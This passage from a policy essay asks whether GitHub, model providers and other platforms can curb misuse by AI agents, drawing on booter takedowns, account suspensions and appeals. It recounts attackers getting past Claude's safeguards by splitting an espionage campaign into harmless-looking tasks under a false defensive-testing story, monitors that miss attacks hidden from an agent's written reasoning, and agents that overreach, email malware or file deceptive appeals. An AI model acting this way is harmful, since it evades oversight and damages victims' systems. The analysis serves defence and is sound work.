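HackForums is the closest parallel to a code host, because it is a private website that banned an activity from its own pages. The ban did not shut down any booters, but it made sellers harder for buyers to find. A replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later imitators failed. An audience may therefore be harder to replace than a server. But police were also acting against the market. Police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers that December, well within the 13 weeks.

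The link to all five events is similarly uncertain, because Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and matched them to events in the news, without a control group. The variation between countries makes coincidence less likely. For example, the Webstresser seizure coincided with falls in the United States and much of Europe, while attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, apparently in retaliation against the Dutch police who led the operation.

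People also don't always switch to an available substitute. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study of vDOS, which switched to Bitcoin after losing access to PayPal. Only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal followed, although vDOS probably remained profitable.

Warnings may reduce misuse in cases where blocking only moves it elsewhere. For about six months from December 2017, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling young people who looked for booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. A code host could warn the operator of an agent that has begun to overreach, if the warning reaches a person and not the agent's own mailbox.

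Interventions may also become less effective when repeated. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a wave of seizures in December 2022 cut denial-of-service attacks worldwide by 20–40% for about six weeks, but another in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

In these cases, blocking usually interrupted misuse for weeks or months. That can help if somebody uses the time to warn victims or fix the weakness. Agents may shorten the interruption, since they can set up new accounts and rewrite their tools faster than the booter operators could.

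### Comparing the services that agents use

The table applies the four conditions to agent misuse. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence available in late 2026, not measurements.

| Service | Does misuse depend on it? | Are substitutes poor? | Is misuse visible? | Can action come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosts | Strong for attacks on their own users, weak for others | Medium: code moves easily, but the audience does not | Medium: bulk activity stands out, but one plausible lie does not | Medium: merging takes time, but a stolen token works at once |
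| CI services | Medium: a source of tokens, but not the only place to run code | Weak: many rivals and cheap servers | Medium: commands are visible, but their purpose may not be | Strong where a maintainer must approve the run |
| Package registries | Strong for malware aimed at a language's programmers | Strong: most languages have one main registry | Medium: the files are open to inspection, but malware can look ordinary | Medium: scans can precede release, but installation may follow within minutes |
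| Cloud providers | Medium: an agent needs a machine, but not a rented one | Weak: small hosts, private machines and stolen ones | Weak: most of the content is private | Weak: complaints usually follow an attack |
| Model providers | Strong if the agent uses a hosted model | Medium: rivals, and models that anyone can download | Strong: instructions and actions pass through | Strong: the provider can refuse a request |
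| Payment services | Medium: free and stolen accounts don't need them | Medium: some sellers accept cryptocurrency | Weak: buying server time looks ordinary | Weak: payment reveals little about later use |

Model providers have the best ratings overall, but those ratings apply only to agents that use their models. Registries rate better than code hosts on the availability of substitutes, because a programmer who installs a Python package by name will nearly always get it from PyPI. An attacker who publishes the same malware elsewhere has to persuade each victim to install it from there.

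The rating for code hosts depends on the agent's target. GitHub is a chokepoint for spam pull requests to its maintainers, because they all pass through its platform. It has much less control over an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, since that attack may never involve a code host. Even attacks on GitHub's users don't depend entirely on GitHub, since an agent can also email them malicious files, as one did in the AISI test.

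### What favours the platforms

GitHub has an audience that attackers would struggle to find elsewhere. An agent can copy malicious code to another host in minutes, but it can't move the maintainers of popular projects or the trust users place in those projects. If HackForums is representative, losing access to an audience is an obstacle even when a replacement site exists.

Large platforms can also compare accounts. In November's attack with stolen accounts, the owner of one project might have seen a single unremarkable pull request. GitHub could see the whole pattern, but no individual maintainer, cloud provider or model provider could.

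GitHub can act without a court order. ConductAtlas quotes the clause in which GitHub reserves the right to "suspend access to any account for any violation" of its acceptable use rules. This power applies even to the projects of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In June 2026, attackers planted password-stealing code in Microsoft's tools for its Azure cloud and for AI coding assistants. According to InternetUA's *Хакери заразили код Microsoft вірусом для крадіжки паролів* (2026), more than 70 Microsoft projects went offline, and their GitHub pages showed notices about a breach of the terms of service. This stopped further downloads from GitHub, and Microsoft restored some of the projects after checking them.

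The response still came too late for anyone who had already downloaded the code, and Microsoft could not say how many people had. Outside analysts first reported the attack. One of the projects had also been compromised in May, and Microsoft had said it had dealt with that problem. GitHub's power to suspend therefore did more to contain the damage than to prevent it.

### What counts against them

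Anyone can run a private code host, since Git and several hosting programs are free, and it is easy to switch to a rival commercial host. A dispute in spring 2026 over an anonymous security researcher called Nightmare-Eclipse showed how quickly code can move. Over six weeks, the researcher published six working programs that exploited Windows flaws Microsoft had not yet fixed. GitHub removed the account on about 23 May. The researcher's GitLab page already had copies of the tools, and GitLab suspended that account on 26 May, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026).

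The code stayed in circulation after two bans in less than a week. Reinhardt reported in *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days* that other users had copied it to rival hosts and were trading it on Telegram before GitHub acted. In the formula, s was close to 1, because an exploit works equally well whichever host someone downloads it from. A malicious pull request, by contrast, has to reach a particular project.

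Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken model providers' control over agents more than they weaken code hosts' control. When an operator runs such a model on private machines, no model provider can refuse the operator's requests. If the agent then attacks projects on GitHub, GitHub may be the only company able to stop it. The spread of these models therefore makes platforms more important and their task harder.

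Attackers can avoid a platform's restrictions on users it distrusts by stealing other people's accounts. The Hacker News reported on a 2026 malware campaign that affected 7,609 GitHub repositories, 86% of which belonged to personal accounts that were more than a year old and had at least five repositories and real activity. Only 16 of the owners looked like throwaway accounts. Stricter rules for new users would have stopped almost none of this campaign, and suspending the accounts would have punished the victims.

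Speed may be the hardest problem. Staff who read a complaint the next morning can't prevent an attack like hackerbot-claw's on Trivy, which took minutes. Software can respond in seconds, but it also suspends innocent people faster than staff can review their appeals.

### What a model provider can catch

The best-known example of what a model provider can detect is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

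In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

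The attackers got past Claude's training by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was running defensive tests. Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, closed the accounts it found, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

The campaign depended heavily on Claude, and Anthropic could compare sessions aimed at different victims. GitHub would probably have seen little of it, because the attacks took place on the victims' own networks. But Anthropic's visibility was imperfect, since the false story worked for a while. Anthropic also acted too late for the organisations the attackers had already entered. The closures may not have stopped the group, which could have moved to another company's model or one it ran itself.

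Anthropic was reporting on its own performance and had an interest in showing that its model was capable and its monitoring worked. It published few technical details that outsiders could use to check the account. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that limitation is little reassurance now.

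Later incidents exposed two other weaknesses in model providers' controls. Approved testers can switch off the providers' filters, as AISI did. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can also miss an attack, as Anthropic's did with the PyPI upload. A code host can inspect the code it receives instead of relying on the agent's reasoning.

Model providers and code hosts could each stop some attacks that the other misses. Suppose a provider stops 60% of attacks on open-source projects and a code host stops 30%. If their failures were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of the attacks would get through, so together they would stop 72%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since an operator careful enough to deceive one company is more likely to deceive the other.

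Sharing information could make the combination stronger. When Anthropic closes an account for attacking software projects, it could tell GitHub which GitHub accounts the agent used. GitHub could also send warnings to Anthropic, and such warnings might have ended the AISI test sooner.

### The cost of suspending the wrong account

GitHub's enforcement has caught a user it did not want to punish. In March 2012, a user called homakov privately reported a security flaw, which GitHub fixed with his help. Two days later, he found another flaw and exploited it without warning the company. GitHub suspended him, reviewed his activity, found no malicious intent and restored his account, apparently within the same day. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), GitHub apologised for not explaining clearly how researchers should report flaws.

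In a well-known 2012 case, a GitHub user broke the rules, so a detector that flagged him would have been technically correct. GitHub still needed a person to judge his intent, which it could not do for millions of flagged accounts.

GitHub now has two procedures for suspended users. Users who accept that they broke the rules can ask for reinstatement after correcting the problem, and those who dispute the decision can appeal within six months. A person decides every appeal. If that person also made the original decision and wants to uphold it, a colleague must review the case independently.

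European Union law also requires some of this. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024, a hosting company that suspends an account or removes content for breaking its rules must generally tell the user why. Platforms above a certain size must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't let software alone decide them. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The law also requires platforms to warn, and then suspend, people who frequently post obviously illegal content.

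Agents complicate these procedures in a way the drafters probably didn't expect. The law gives rights to people and organisations that use a service, not to software. But a platform may not know whether an appeal comes from one of them or from an agent, as the agent's appeal in AISI's test showed. An operator with hundreds of suspended accounts could have a model write a different, plausible appeal for each. If staff must read them all, honest users will wait longer. Dismissing appeals quickly would avoid the delay but harm the people the procedure exists to protect.

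It would help if GitHub restored an agent's account only after a human operator had confirmed responsibility for it and explained what had changed. For a first offence with little damage, GitHub could leave the account open but stop the agent from contacting strangers' projects while the appeal is pending. This would fit GitHub's stated aim of restricting content as narrowly as possible.

### What GitHub's figures leave out

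Outsiders can't yet tell how often GitHub suspends the wrong account. A summary on GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 8,829 accounts hidden, 182 accounts restricted and 30,371 projects disabled. It doesn't state the year, but the figures are from 2024, because the summary also lists 456 claims that a project helped people get around copyright protection. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* gives 645 such claims for 2025, up 41% from the year before.

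The three totals appear under the heading "Appeals and reinstatements", so they may count either restrictions or reversals. Either way, they can't include all the abusive accounts that GitHub closes. At its peak rate in 2022, the mining operation PURPLEURCHIN alone would have opened 8,829 GitHub accounts in about one to two days.

According to its *Developer policy update*, GitHub has since added full-year 2025 figures and redesigned its charts of abuse-related restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. But it doesn't appear to publish how many suspended accounts were running agents, or how many suspensions were mistakes.

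The number of successful appeals would be useful, but it wouldn't show how many suspensions were wrong, because many wrongly suspended users may leave without appealing. If GitHub suspended 10,000 accounts, 500 users appealed and 200 won, that would be 40% of appeals and 2% of suspensions, but neither figure would be the true error rate. GitHub could estimate that rate better by having staff review a random sample of all suspensions, including uncontested ones. It could also publish how long people waited for a decision, since a wrongly suspended maintainer may miss an urgent security fix in the meantime.

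### Platforms that sell agents

To block agents, GitHub would have to restrict a service it sells. GitHub's *When chat is the wrong UI* appears alongside an announcement that Copilot customers can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which GitHub describes as suited to long, autonomous tasks. The largest cloud providers also sell services for running agents, and model providers earn money from nearly every step an agent takes.

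GitHub has a commercial interest in stopping crude or expensive abuse, because malware and outages drive customers away and heavy use by agents is expensive to serve. That interest is a less reliable safeguard when GitHub earns the revenue and somebody else bears the burden, as when a volunteer has to review an agent's mediocre pull request. The option to skip approval for Copilot's workflows also traded some safety for convenience.

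A conflict of interest can also make a platform too strict. GitHub could treat rivals' agents with more suspicion than its own, or remove material that embarrasses its owner, Microsoft. The removal of the researcher Nightmare-Eclipse raised the second concern, because the exploits attacked Microsoft software. Critics of such bans argue that defenders use published exploits to test their systems, and that GitHub's own rules protect research with legitimate uses. The case for the ban is that ready-made attacks on unfixed flaws put every Windows user at risk. GitLab, which Microsoft doesn't own, suspended the same researcher three days later, so Microsoft's ownership of GitHub probably doesn't fully explain the ban.

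The spam merchants' banks offer a precedent for dealing with companies that profit from what they are supposed to police. Every card payment carries a code for the type of goods, and Visa imposed substantial fines on banks whose merchants disguised risky sales. Levchenko and colleagues found that all of their software purchases and 85% of their pharmacy purchases had the right code, even though the banks earned money from spam. The threat of an outside penalty seems to have kept the codes fairly accurate, but accurate coding did not stop the sales.

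No comparable body fines GitHub for failing to label an agent or for treating Copilot more leniently than competing agents. GitHub could partly make up for this by publishing suspensions, errors and successful appeals separately for Copilot and for other companies' agents, and by letting an independent auditor check the underlying records.
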